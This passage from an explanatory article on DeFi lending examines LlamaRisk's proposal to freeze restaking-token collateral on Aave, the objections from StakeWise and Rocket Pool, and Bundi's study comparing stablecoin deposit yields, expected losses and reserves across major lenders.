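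The tBTC collateral figure comes from Basis Desk's *Aave Freezes tBTC Reserve Amid Threshold Pause* (2026) and is the reserve's total deposits on 31 October. Aave froze the reserve after Threshold, which issues tBTC, stopped minting and redeeming the token.

If Aave had frozen rsETH on Core before April, the attacker could not have borrowed there. The plan did not cover L2 markets, so blocking the Arbitrum loans would have required similar rules there. A freeze also does little about existing loans. At November prices, users still owed about 290,000 WETH against rsETH on Core, down from about 502,000 in April. If these loans are treated as a single position, another 15.12% loss would leave about $55 million of bad debt.

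LlamaRisk wanted to arrange voluntary repayments with token issuers and large borrowers first. If that failed, it would consider gradually reducing liquidation thresholds or raising borrowing rates. Riskier tokens could move to V4, where Aave can also charge more for loans against weaker collateral.

The plan's main inconsistency is that it keeps weETH on Core. weETH, Ether.fi's token, also depends on restaking, and Greenfield had given it 8 points, one fewer than rsETH on Ethereum. Users had deposited about 1.17 million weETH on Core by August, several times the amount of rsETH left there in November. weETH is easier to sell than rsETH, but a serious failure at Ether.fi could cause larger losses for WETH depositors.

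Two issuers objected to LlamaRisk grouping their tokens with the others. StakeWise's founder, Dmitri, asked for a separate vote on osETH, which has extra collateral behind it. Rocket Pool's general manager, Darren, wanted Aave to remove rETH from the plan and assess it separately, according to EconoTimes' *Rocket Pool Seeks a Separate Aave Risk Review for rETH Token* (2026).

Rocket Pool had the stronger case on leverage. Debt against rETH was only 43% of the collateral's value, and most of it was in stablecoins, so few users were looping. For osETH, the ratio was 92%, close to rsETH's. But averages can hide risky individual loans, and leverage was only part of LlamaRisk's argument.

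As of 14 November, AAVE holders had not voted on the plan, and no vote was scheduled. If they approved it, the freezes would enter Aave's binding approval process.

### Are depositors paid for these risks?

LlamaRisk justified the freeze by arguing that WETH and stablecoin depositors carry outside risks without earning more, while loopers keep the profit. Bundi examines whether DeFi depositors earn enough to compensate for hacks, fraud and technical failures. The study covers 1,075 such events from February 2020 to May 2026, which caused $9.45 billion in losses.

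For lending platforms, Bundi fitted one statistical model to the size of past losses and another to their frequency, then simulated 200,000 years. This gave an expected yearly loss and an extreme loss, exceeded in only one simulated year in a thousand. For the lending sector as a whole, the extreme loss was 18% of TVL. Bundi compared these results with lenders' reserves and with the yield on stablecoin deposits, measured against a 3.70% return on US Treasury bills:

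| Lender | Yield | Difference from Treasury bills | Expected yearly loss | Share of extreme loss covered by reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave V3 | 3.36% | −0.34 points | 0.64% | 9% |
| SparkLend | 2.84% | −0.86 points | 0.60% | 5% |
| Compound V3 | 2.85% | −0.85 points | 0.55% | 6% |
| Morpho | 4.60% | +0.90 points | 0.62% | No reserve |
| Fluid | 6.27% | +2.57 points | 0.52% | No reserve |

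Someone with $10,000 of stablecoins on Aave would have earned $336 a year at that rate, $34 less than from Treasury bills. They would also have faced an expected loss of $64 before any help from Aave's reserve. The reserve held $360 million, enough to cover losses for several average years but not losses from a disaster.

Lenders without reserves generally paid depositors more. Among the ten largest lenders, the median yield was 0.39 points above Treasury bills for those without a reserve and 0.86 points below for those with one. This suggests that depositors demand some compensation for weaker protection, but Bundi notes that lenders with reserves also tend to be larger and older, which may make depositors willing to accept lower yields.

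The estimate of extreme losses is very uncertain. It falls from 18% of TVL to 5% if Bundi instead uses the loss exceeded in one year in a hundred. Bundi also assumes that all lenders face the same risk per dollar held, whatever collateral they accept.

Aave protected WETH depositors less than the single reserve figure suggests, because only Umbrella's WETH stakes, about $54 million in April, covered them. The study also measures only lost money, so it leaves out the main harm to WETH depositors who waited for the repair, which was losing access to their deposits.

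Bundi recommends that lenders and the apps people use to reach them publish past losses, reserves and the share of an extreme loss those reserves would cover. These figures would help depositors judge whether a yield is worth the risk. But WETH depositors in April would not have learned from them that their ether depended on a bridge with one verifier.
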